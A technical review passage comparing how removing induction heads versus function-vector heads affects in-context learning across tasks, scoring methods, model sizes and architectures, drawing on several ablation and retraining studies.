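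## Which task is tested and how success is measured

Removing the same heads in the same way can ruin a model's accuracy on one task and barely change it on another. One likely reason is that copying from the prompt solves some tasks completely and others hardly at all. This table orders the main kinds of task, starting with those where copying helps most:

| Task | Example | Where the answer comes from |
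|---|---|---|
| Ordered recall | Repeat a list of letters | The list, directly after the earlier copy of the current letter |
| Choosing from a list | Give the first of five words | The query itself |
| Patterns with arbitrary labels | Label X H X H as "Foo" | The examples, once the model has matched the pattern |
| Classification with ordinary labels | Label a review "positive" | The examples and the meaning of the label |
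| Word pairs | Name a country's capital | The model's own knowledge |

If induction heads help mainly by copying, removing them should harm ordered recall most and word pairs least. The evidence broadly fits this prediction, but the tasks don't rank as neatly by harm as they appear to in the table.

### Repeating a list in order

In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They put 500 common words in random order, repeated a word from the middle of the list at the end, and recorded the probability each model assigned to the word that had followed it the first time. In the list "cup river lamp door river", that word is "lamp". They averaged over 5,000 random orders so that familiar pairs such as "blue" and "sky" would not affect the result.

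The team then disabled heads in order of induction score. These are the probabilities of the next list word in the base models, in percent:

| Base model | Intact | 100 induction heads removed | 100 random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 7.1 | 0.21 | 0.48 |
| Qwen | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| Llama | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.93 |
| Mistral | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

An even spread over the 500 words would give each a probability of 0.2%, so only Gemma gives the next list word a high probability. Qwen still gives that word a higher probability than the other words in the list, and removing induction heads eliminates most of this difference. Base Mistral tends to predict the repeated word again. Its instruction-tuned version does predict the next word, with a probability of 4.3% after one induction head is removed and 1.4% after 100 are removed. Llama gives the next word barely more probability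 than the other words even before any heads are removed, so removing them can reduce this difference only slightly.

Removing random heads raised the probability in every model except base Gemma, where removing 100 random heads did nearly as much damage as removing 100 induction heads. Bajaj and colleagues suggest that some heads normally work against this kind of recall. If so, their control removed some of those heads but kept the strongest induction heads, because it spared the 300 heads with the highest induction scores.

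Some of these figures may be unreliable. The average induction score across all heads in base Llama-3.1-8B is 0.34, whereas Crosbie and Shutova found that only about 3% of heads in the closely related Llama-3-8B reach 0.3. The ranking may therefore miss the usual induction heads, which could contribute to the weak effect in Llama. In base Gemma, the probability after removing the top 20 heads was 5.3%, slightly higher than after removing 20 random heads. Nearly all the drop came when the next ten were removed. The results for the largest removals also look wrong. In three of the base models, removing 150 random heads gives exactly the same probability as removing 250, and removing 200 gives the same as removing 300. We therefore rely only on results for removals of up to 100 heads.

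A second experiment used few-shot prompts. Each prompt contained lists of 14 different letters, each followed by a copy, and ended with a tenth list for the model to copy. The measure was how often the model, having produced one letter, went on to the letter that came next in the list. Mistral and Gemma did not learn the task reliably, so the results cover only Llama and Qwen:

| Model | Intact | 50 induction | 50 random | 100 induction | 100 random |
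|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, base | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Llama, instruction-tuned | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Qwen, base | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Qwen, instruction-tuned | 0.97 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

Removing 50 induction heads does more damage than removing 50 random heads in all four models, and in three of them the gap is at least 0.6. Llama's weak effect on the 500-word lists therefore does not mean that it lacks heads for ordered recall. It may need examples before it repeats a bare list of words. Removing 100 heads is less informative, because it does severe damage whichever heads the experimenters choose. The results also vary widely between prompts, with standard deviations of 0.3 or more in many of the conditions where the model partly fails.

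Even here, the model needs slightly more than literal induction, because it has to prefer the most recent list to the others. The lists draw on 25 letters, so a given letter appears about ten times, on average, in the earlier lists and their copies, usually followed by a different letter than in the most recent list.

Removing a single head may do little harm even on a pure copying task. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) compares the effect of zeroing the head with the highest induction score to that of zeroing random heads in eight small models. Zeroing the induction head did significantly more harm in OPT-125M, Pythia 160M and Pythia 410M, but the effect was weak or not significant in the GPT-2 models. Zeroing the MLP in the same layer did at least as much damage as zeroing the head. In Pythia 70M, for example, it lowered the copying score by 2.16, compared with 1.41 for the head. A small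 loss after removing one head is therefore poor evidence that a task doesn't need copying.

### From letter patterns to word pairs

In the letter tasks, the right label appears in the prompt, but the model has to match patterns to choose it. With ten examples, removing the 1% of heads with the highest induction scores lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy to 60% or less on two of the three tasks, where chance is 50%. Crosbie and Shutova also give the cleanest evidence for the order in the table, since the same removal lowered accuracy on film reviews by about 2 points with ordinary labels and 23 with arbitrary ones.

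Yin and Steinhardt class 16 of their 19 test tasks as abstractive. The other three are extractive, meaning the answer appears in the prompt: picking the first of five words, picking the animal out of three words, and finding an organisation in a sentence. An average over all 19 tasks could hide a large effect on these three. If removing induction heads lowered accuracy by 40 points on each extractive task and had no effect on the others, the average would fall by only 6.3 points.

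The 19 test tasks don't include naming capitals, because Yin and Steinhardt used that task to compute FV scores. The most similar test tasks are naming the country a park is in and translating single words from English to German or French to English. The appendix plots each task separately, but the discussion covers only the averages. Averaging the extractive and abstractive tasks separately would be an easy way to test whether the effect of removing induction heads depends on copying.

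The task-by-task plots also show that some word-pair results are not very informative. None of the four GPT-2 models reaches 10% accuracy on English to German, so removing heads could hardly lower their scores. Llama 2 7B stays above 20% at naming the instrument a musician plays, whichever heads the experimenters remove, but picking one of the task's four possible answers at random would give about 25%.

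Tasks like this one are less abstractive than they look, because the right answer is usually in the prompt. With ten examples and four equally common answers, at least one example contains the right answer 94% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁰). A model that knows nothing about the musician can therefore get some questions right by repeating an answer from the examples.

### Keeping the answer out of the examples

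Şahin and colleagues measured how much this kind of repetition matters. They tested their ordinary model and their Hapax model, whose training loss left out the tokens that induction could predict, on abstractive tasks with five random examples, then again with examples that never contained the query's answer. These are some of the accuracies, in percent:

| Task | Ordinary, random examples | Ordinary, answer kept out | Hapax, random examples | Hapax, answer kept out |
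|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review to sentiment | 64.6 | 2.7 | 17.4 | 36.8 |
| News story to topic | 32.7 | 0.3 | 5.6 | 7.4 |
| Person to instrument | 23.9 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 3.5 |
| Person to occupation | 18.5 | 0.4 | 4.4 | 2.6 |
| Park to country | 12.8 | 11.3 | 16.8 | 16.8 |
| French to English | 11.0 | 11.0 | 11.9 | 11.9 |
| Country to capital | 29.6 | 30.7 | 42.3 | 42.3 |
| Present to past tense | 55.3 | 55.3 | 78.2 | 78.2 |

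On the first four tasks, the ordinary model gets almost nothing right when the examples don't include the answer, so it probably scored mostly by repeating answers from the examples. Three of these tasks (news topics, instruments and occupations) are also among Yin and Steinhardt's test tasks. Larger models presumably know more of the answers and rely less on repetition, but a task's position in the order evidently depends on both the kind of question and how often its answers recur.

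The Hapax model does much worse than the ordinary model on those four tasks with random examples, and somewhat better on the other four. Over the 28 extractive tasks, the ordinary model averages 51% and the Hapax model 30%, by our calculation. On picking the first of five words, the ordinary model's accuracy is 95.6% and the Hapax model's is 17.1%, slightly below the 20% expected from guessing. On picking the last of five, the figures are 51.5% and 44.0%, and on picking a colour out of five words there is no significant difference. Some extractive tasks therefore seem to need little induction, even though the answer is in the prompt.

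With random examples, the ordinary model leads the Hapax model slightly across all 34 abstractive tasks (20.6% to 19.5%). This lead comes from three sentence-level tasks: sentiment, news topics and the multiple-choice test CommonsenseQA. We calculate that the Hapax model would lead without these three tasks (20.4% to 18.8%).

When the examples left out the right answer, the Hapax model scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%, but we would not read this as a seven-point advantage in ability. The Hapax model's training seems to have taught it to avoid repeating text, which helps when the right answer isn't in the examples. This is clearest in the sentiment task. If the right answer is "positive", leaving it out means that all five examples are labelled "negative", and a model that avoids repetition will tend towards "positive" whether or not it can classify the review correctly. In a larger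 pair of models, with 2.8 billion parameters, the Hapax model's accuracy on sentiment rose from 28.8% with random examples to 86.7% with the answer left out. The ordinary model's failure is also understandable, since five identical labels are a reason to give the same label again.

The comparison is fairer on tasks whose answers rarely recur. On four tasks about word forms and meanings, such as plurals and antonyms, the Hapax model averages 39.8% and the ordinary model 30.3%, and keeping the answer out of the examples barely changes either score. On eight translation tasks, the averages are 6.1% and 4.3%. Part of the Hapax model's advantage may come from no longer repeating wrong answers, but its high accuracy on the past tense strongly suggests that this kind of learning does not need strong induction heads.

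### What retraining and removal can each show

The Hapax model also learned from fewer tokens, which alone might have damaged its copying. To check, Şahin and colleagues trained a third model for 5,000 steps, leaving the same number of tokens out of the loss but choosing them at random. This model repeated random sequences with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for the Hapax model at the same step. The Hapax model therefore copies poorly because of which tokens the team left out, rather than how many.

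They had earlier tried to suppress induction directly by penalising its attention pattern during training. This lowered the induction scores, but the model still learned to copy by attending one position further along and picking up the information there. They also tried resetting any head whose induction score passed 0.3, but the 160-million-parameter model ended up with three times as many high-scoring heads as usual. These failures indicate that a model can copy through heads that the induction score misses.

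Training a model under conditions where copying rarely helps shows whether an ability can develop without strong induction heads. Removing the heads from a trained model cannot show this, because the model has had no chance to learn another way of doing the task. Removal can also give later layers inputs unlike those they received in training. Training a new model avoids this because its later layers develop alongside its heads.

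The Hapax result leaves open whether an ordinary model uses induction heads on abstractive tasks. A model that has these heads might rely on them, even if a model without them could learn another way to do the tasks. The only way to find out whether a particular trained model depends on them is to remove them from that model.

In an experiment in the appendix, removing just two previous-token heads, which supply induction heads with the information they match on, lowered the ordinary model's accuracy to nearly zero. The Hapax model's accuracy fell more gradually. Şahin and colleagues conclude that the Hapax model spreads its few-shot learning over more mechanisms. The experiment shows that a model can depend heavily on a component it could have learned to do without. It does not prove that the ordinary model relied on induction heads, because that model might have needed the two heads for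 something other than induction.

The team also removed FV heads and heads with high induction scores, and found that the FV heads mattered more for abstractive tasks, which agrees with Yin and Steinhardt. Together, the two kinds of experiment are fairly strong evidence that word-pair tasks do not need strong induction heads. They are much weaker evidence against the importance of induction heads for ordered recall or letter patterns.

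### Token-loss difference

Yin and Steinhardt repeated their removals with exclusion, this time measuring the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, averaged over 10,000 ordinary texts. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this measure more than removing FV heads did, which is the opposite of the result for few-shot accuracy.

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* reports how much the loss rises at each position of a 4,096-token text when 9% of heads are removed. Beyond the first few tokens, removing FV heads does more harm early in the text than removing induction heads, but that harm mostly levels off, while the harm from removing induction heads keeps growing. The token-loss difference subtracts the loss at one position from the loss at another, so damage that is equal at both cancels out.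 It may therefore miss much of the harm from removing FV heads.

Suppose removing FV heads raises the loss by 0.5 at both the 50th and the 500th token, while removing induction heads raises it by 0.1 at the 50th and 0.3 at the 500th. Removing the FV heads raises the loss more at both positions but leaves the token-loss difference unchanged, while removing the induction heads lowers the difference by 0.2.

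Opportunities to copy also increase with position. At the 500th token, an induction head can search almost 500 earlier pairs of tokens for a match, compared with fewer than 50 at the 50th. Şahin and colleagues recalculated the measure on texts where copying could predict neither token. The abrupt rise early in the ordinary model's training disappeared, and the ordinary and Hapax models no longer differed significantly. On texts of all kinds, the measure settled at about 0.42 nats for the ordinary model in two repeat runs, but fell below zero for the Hapax model. Copying therefore seems to account for most of the measure's value on ordinary text.

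Olsson and colleagues measured the token-loss difference rather than few-shot accuracy, so their removals are not good evidence about accuracy. Their findings are compatible with Yin and Steinhardt's, because induction heads do matter more for the token-loss difference, at least in all but the smallest of Yin and Steinhardt's models. Crosbie and Shutova also measured accuracy, so the contrast between letter patterns and word pairs is a more promising explanation for their disagreement with Yin and Steinhardt. This explanation could be tested by removing Crosbie and Shutova's heads from Llama-3-8B and measuring accuracy on Yin and Steinhardt's abstractive tasks.

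### Which answers count as correct

Accuracy also depends on which answers the model may give. Crosbie and Shutova compare only the permitted labels, while Şahin and colleagues let the model write up to eight tokens and count the answer as correct only if it begins with the right word.

The Hapax model's sentiment score shows how much the scoring method can matter. Its 17.4% is far below the 50% expected from choosing between the two labels at random, so it must often have written something other than a label, unless it usually chose the wrong one. If the scoring had considered only the two labels, the model might well have reached 50%. Its gap to the ordinary model's 64.6% would then have been about 15 points instead of 47, assuming the ordinary model's score stayed the same. The same probably applies to news topics, where it scored 5.6% on a task with four possible topics.

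The position of ordinary classification in the order therefore depends partly on the scoring rule. If the model can answer with any word, it has to get the labels from the examples, and copying them is an obvious way to do so. If the experimenter supplies the labels, the model can often choose the correct one based on the text's meaning, without copying. This fits Yang, Cho and Inoue's finding that most of the accuracy lost after removing induction heads came from answers that were not labels.

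Restricting the answers is also less natural for word pairs, because the experimenter has to decide which wrong answers to include. A model could pick "Lima" over "Foo" and "Bar" just by selecting the only city, but to pick it over "Quito" and "Bogotá", it would also have to match the capital to Peru.

The apparent effect of a removal can also depend on whether it is measured by probability or accuracy. In base Qwen, removing 100 induction heads cut the average probability of the next list word by about 80%, from 0.17% to 0.03%. Accuracy on the same test would hardly have changed, because a word with so low a probability would rarely be the intact model's first choice. The few-shot version of the recall task is more useful for comparison with the other studies, because the intact models almost always continue the list correctly, so a failure after the removal is a real loss of ability.

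## Model size and architecture

Yin and Steinhardt give model size as one reason their results differ from earlier ones, because much of the early work on induction heads used very small models. But size can't explain their disagreement with Crosbie and Shutova. Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads matter less in larger models, yet Crosbie and Shutova found large effects in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, which are larger than any model Yin and Steinhardt tested.

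### The trend with size

In Pythia 70M, the smallest model, removing induction heads lowers few-shot accuracy about as much as removing FV heads. In larger models, removing FV heads lowers accuracy more, and the gap widens with size. Yin and Steinhardt take this as evidence against strong versions of "universality", the hypothesis that different models learn the same mechanisms.

The gap between the effects of removing induction heads and FV heads could widen with model size partly because it is measured in percentage points. Small models answer fewer questions correctly, so they have less accuracy to lose. Suppose removing induction heads always lowers a model's accuracy by a quarter and removing FV heads always lowers it by half. A model that starts at 20% would fall to 15% or 10%, a gap of five points. A model that starts at 60% would fall to 45% or 30%, a gap of 15 points, although the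 heads are equally important in both models. This effect would not explain why removing induction heads does no more harm than removing random heads in models with more than a billion parameters, which is the more informative part of the trend. The result for Pythia 70M is also fragile, since the top 2% of its heads is a single head.

The effect on the token-loss difference also depends on model size. In the smallest models, neither kind of removal changes this difference much more than random removal does. Above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads has the larger effect, but the gap shrinks as the models get larger.

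Larger models may also have more spare induction heads. When Richard Wang removed five induction heads, the smallest GPT-2 lost 60.8% of its gain from repeated text, but GPT-2 medium lost only 4.7% and GPT-2 large 3.6%. Five heads are a smaller share of a larger model, so the loss should shrink somewhat with size. Even so, the results suggest that a large model may lose little because other heads took over the copying, not because it had stopped using induction. Yin and Steinhardt removed up to 20% of heads, so this ambiguity affects their larger removals less than their smallest ones.

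### FV scores and the width of heads

Yin and Steinhardt found no upward trend in FV scores as model size increased, though we might expect one if FV heads become more important in larger models. The highest FV scores were in Pythia 1B and Pythia 1.4B, while Pythia 70M and Llama 2 7B had very low ones. Induction scores were similar at all sizes.

They suggest that FV heads are stronger in models whose heads are wide for the model's size. Heads in Pythia 1B work with vectors of 256 numbers and those in Pythia 1.4B with vectors of 128, compared with 64 to 80 in other models of about that size. They also suggest that Pythia 70M may score low because it is too small to develop FV heads, and Llama 2 because of something in its architecture. The choice of tasks is a more likely cause for Llama 2 7B, because Todd and colleagues found much higher scores in that model.

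The suggestion about width is hard to assess with so few models. It might explain why adding a function vector worked poorly in Pythia 2.8B, whose heads have 80 dimensions. But adding one worked well in Pythia 6.9B, which should do even worse if width matters relative to the number of parameters. Pythia 6.9B has about 19 dimensions per head for every billion parameters, compared with 29 in Pythia 2.8B.

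A simpler explanation for the missing trend is that the FV score measures one head at a time. Suppose a group of heads together raises the probability of the right answer by 0.2, and their effects add up. With four heads, each would score 0.05, and with 20, each would score 0.01. Removing the whole group would do the same harm in both cases. The top 2% is about three heads in Pythia 1B and 20 in Pythia 6.9B, so individual scores could easily fall with size while the group remained just as important. This doesn't explain the high scores in Pythia 1.4B, which has as many heads as Pythia 410M, so width may also play a part.

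### Llama 2 7B and Llama-3-8B

The most useful comparison is between Llama 2 7B and Llama-3-8B, which are nearly the same size and have the same number of layers and heads. Removing induction heads did little harm to few-shot accuracy in Llama 2 7B when Yin and Steinhardt spared the top FV heads, but it lowered accuracy in Llama-3-8B by up to 31.6 points in Crosbie and Shutova's tests. The difference of a billion parameters is unlikely to explain this gap.

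The models differ in other ways, but the studies also used different tasks and replacement vectors and treated FV heads differently. Running both protocols on both models would separate the effect of the model from that of the method, and would take only two new sets of experiments.

Three of the researchers who proposed the distinction between recognition and learning heads have applied the same method to both models. In *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry*, Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six classification datasets with eight examples per prompt. They ranked heads by how strongly they attended to the example labels, set the outputs of the top 10% to zero, and let the model answer with any token.

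They also ran a test in which the model had to name a famous person's profession and none of the four examples had the right answer. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Model | Intact | Induction heads removed | Random heads removed | Professions, intact | Professions, induction heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 66.2 | 1.2 | 36.5 | 60.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.1 | 0.7 | 48.2 | 54.4 | 3.3 |
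| Gemma 7B | 79.1 | 5.7 | 40.8 | 50.0 | 25.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 76.2 | 0.0 | 47.9 | 68.9 | 6.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 74.8 | 1.2 | 73.5 | 52.2 | 0.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 80.6 | 2.5 | 79.1 | 57.8 | 37.8 |
| Llama-3-70B | 81.1 | 0.9 | 77.9 | 61.1 | 26.7 |

Llama 2 7B and Llama-3-8B behave almost identically on the classification datasets, whether the experimenters remove induction heads or random ones. This suggests that the opposite conclusions about these two models are due more to the methods than to the models.

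Yang and colleagues' experiment does not show which conclusion is right. Ranking heads by their attention to labels probably selects many FV heads, since the strongest FV heads in GPT-J also attend mostly to the examples' answers, and Yang and colleagues did not exclude FV heads from removal. The near-zero accuracies also imply that the models had mostly stopped answering with labels, since choosing labels at random would have scored far higher. Without any examples, the intact Llama-3-8B scores 0.3% under the same scoring rule.

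Models of similar size can respond differently to the removal of induction heads. In the few-shot list-copying test in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, removing 50 induction heads impaired base Qwen2.5-7B far more than it did base Llama-3.1-8B.

### The largest models tested

In the table, removing 10% of heads at random lowers accuracy by 27 to 38 points in the four models with up to eight billion parameters, but by only one to three points in the three larger models. The gap between removing induction heads and removing random heads is therefore about 48 points in Llama-3-8B and 77 in both 70B models. Under this method, induction heads stand out more from random heads in larger models, the reverse of the trend Yin and Steinhardt found.

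The results differ on the professions task, where the two 70B models keep 65% and 44% of their accuracy without the induction heads, while most of the smaller models keep almost none. Larger models may have better ways of producing an answer they can't copy. But Gemma 7B keeps about half its accuracy, so size can't be the only factor. The test also has only 90 queries.

Llama 2 70B and Llama-3-70B, at 70 billion parameters each, are the largest models in any of these removal studies, slightly larger than OPT-66B. Song and colleagues used these two models for their test on school mathematics. None of the studies covers a leading model of 2026.

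The comparison between induction heads and FV heads with exclusion is central to the dispute, but it has been run only on models with up to seven billion parameters. Todd and colleagues showed that adding a function vector works in Llama 2 70B, but finding out whether a model of that size depends more on its FV heads than on its induction heads would require a removal experiment.

### Standard, grown and looped models

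In October 2026, Ferdinand Kapl and colleagues repeated Yin and Steinhardt's comparison on new models, in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*. They trained three models on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order. Each passes a token through 36 layers of 16 heads, but the layers come about in different ways:

- The standard model has three billion parameters and 36 separate layers from the start.
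- The grown model begins with four layers. At intervals during training, the researchers duplicate the middle four layers, and the copies then train independently, until the model has 36.
- The looped model has ten layers, a block of eight layers that runs twice, and ten more layers. It has only 28 separate layers and about 2.45 billion parameters.

Kapl and colleagues removed 1% to 20% of the heads (5 to 115 of 576) by mean ablation, keeping the top 2% of heads of the other kind. In the looped model, they counted each head in the repeated block as two, one for each pass. They used Yin and Steinhardt's 19 test tasks with ten examples, but scored answers by F1, which here measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

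In all three models, removing FV heads lowered few-shot scores more than removing induction heads did. This strengthens Yin and Steinhardt's main finding because it comes from a different team and newly trained models. Removing induction heads again had the larger effect on the token-loss difference.

The relative importance of induction heads and FV heads depended on the architecture. When the researchers removed larger shares of heads, losing induction heads hurt the grown and looped models more than the standard one, both on few-shot tasks and on the token-loss difference. The harm from losing induction heads also keeps growing late in long texts. In the grown and looped models, induction heads eventually became more important than FV heads for predicting the next token, while in the standard model FV heads remained more important up to the end of the 4,096-token texts.

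The way the grown model develops may partly explain why it relies more on induction heads. Ten of its twelve strongest induction heads descend from just two heads in the original four-layer model, which were already doing induction before the first duplication. Growth therefore copies induction heads that formed early, and the grown model ends training with higher induction scores than the standard model. This can't be the whole explanation, because the looped model also relies more on induction heads even though its top scores end up close to the standard model's.

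Two details of the method limit what the few-shot result shows. The extra harm in the grown and looped models appears mainly in the larger removals, which probably include many heads with modest induction scores. In the few-shot test, the researchers replaced a head's output only at the last token of the prompt and at the generated tokens, whereas for ordinary text they replaced it at every token. The heads could still function normally on the few-shot examples, so the test may miss part of what induction heads contribute.

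When the experiments were repeated with models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, FV heads were again important, but the effect of removing them from the grown and looped models, compared with the standard one, varied with model size and type. The finding that induction heads matter more in grown and looped models therefore rests mainly on the 3B models, each trained once.

The three sizes also don't isolate the effect of scale. The 1.7B models were trained on 419 billion tokens, over four times as many as the 3B models, and on a different mixture of text. On nine multiple-choice benchmarks, the standard 1.7B model does slightly better than the standard 3B model (63.0% against 61.3%).

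### Grouped-query attention

The models in the original dispute differ in their attention architecture. Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values, while in the Pythia models, GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B every head has its own. Neither Crosbie and Shutova nor Yin and Steinhardt tested whether this difference affects induction heads, which Crosbie and Shutova list as a limitation.

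Sharing keys between attention heads could affect the results of removing induction heads. An induction head needs keys that represent the preceding token. If four heads share such keys, all four can use them to find the same match, so induction heads might tend to form in groups. Removing one head's output would leave the keys in place for the other three. A random head from the same layer might also be in the same group as an induction head, which would make it a poor control.

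The standard 3B model that Kapl and colleagues trained uses grouped-query attention, in which the 16 heads in each layer share four sets of keys and values. FV heads still mattered more than induction heads for its few-shot scores, so grouped-query attention does not by itself reverse Yin and Steinhardt's result. It could still change how much harm removing induction heads does. Their 1.7B models give every head its own keys and values, but they differ from the 3B models in too many other ways for a fair comparison. Measuring the effect would require testing two models that differ only in their type of attention, using both letter patterns and Yin and Steinhardt's tasks.
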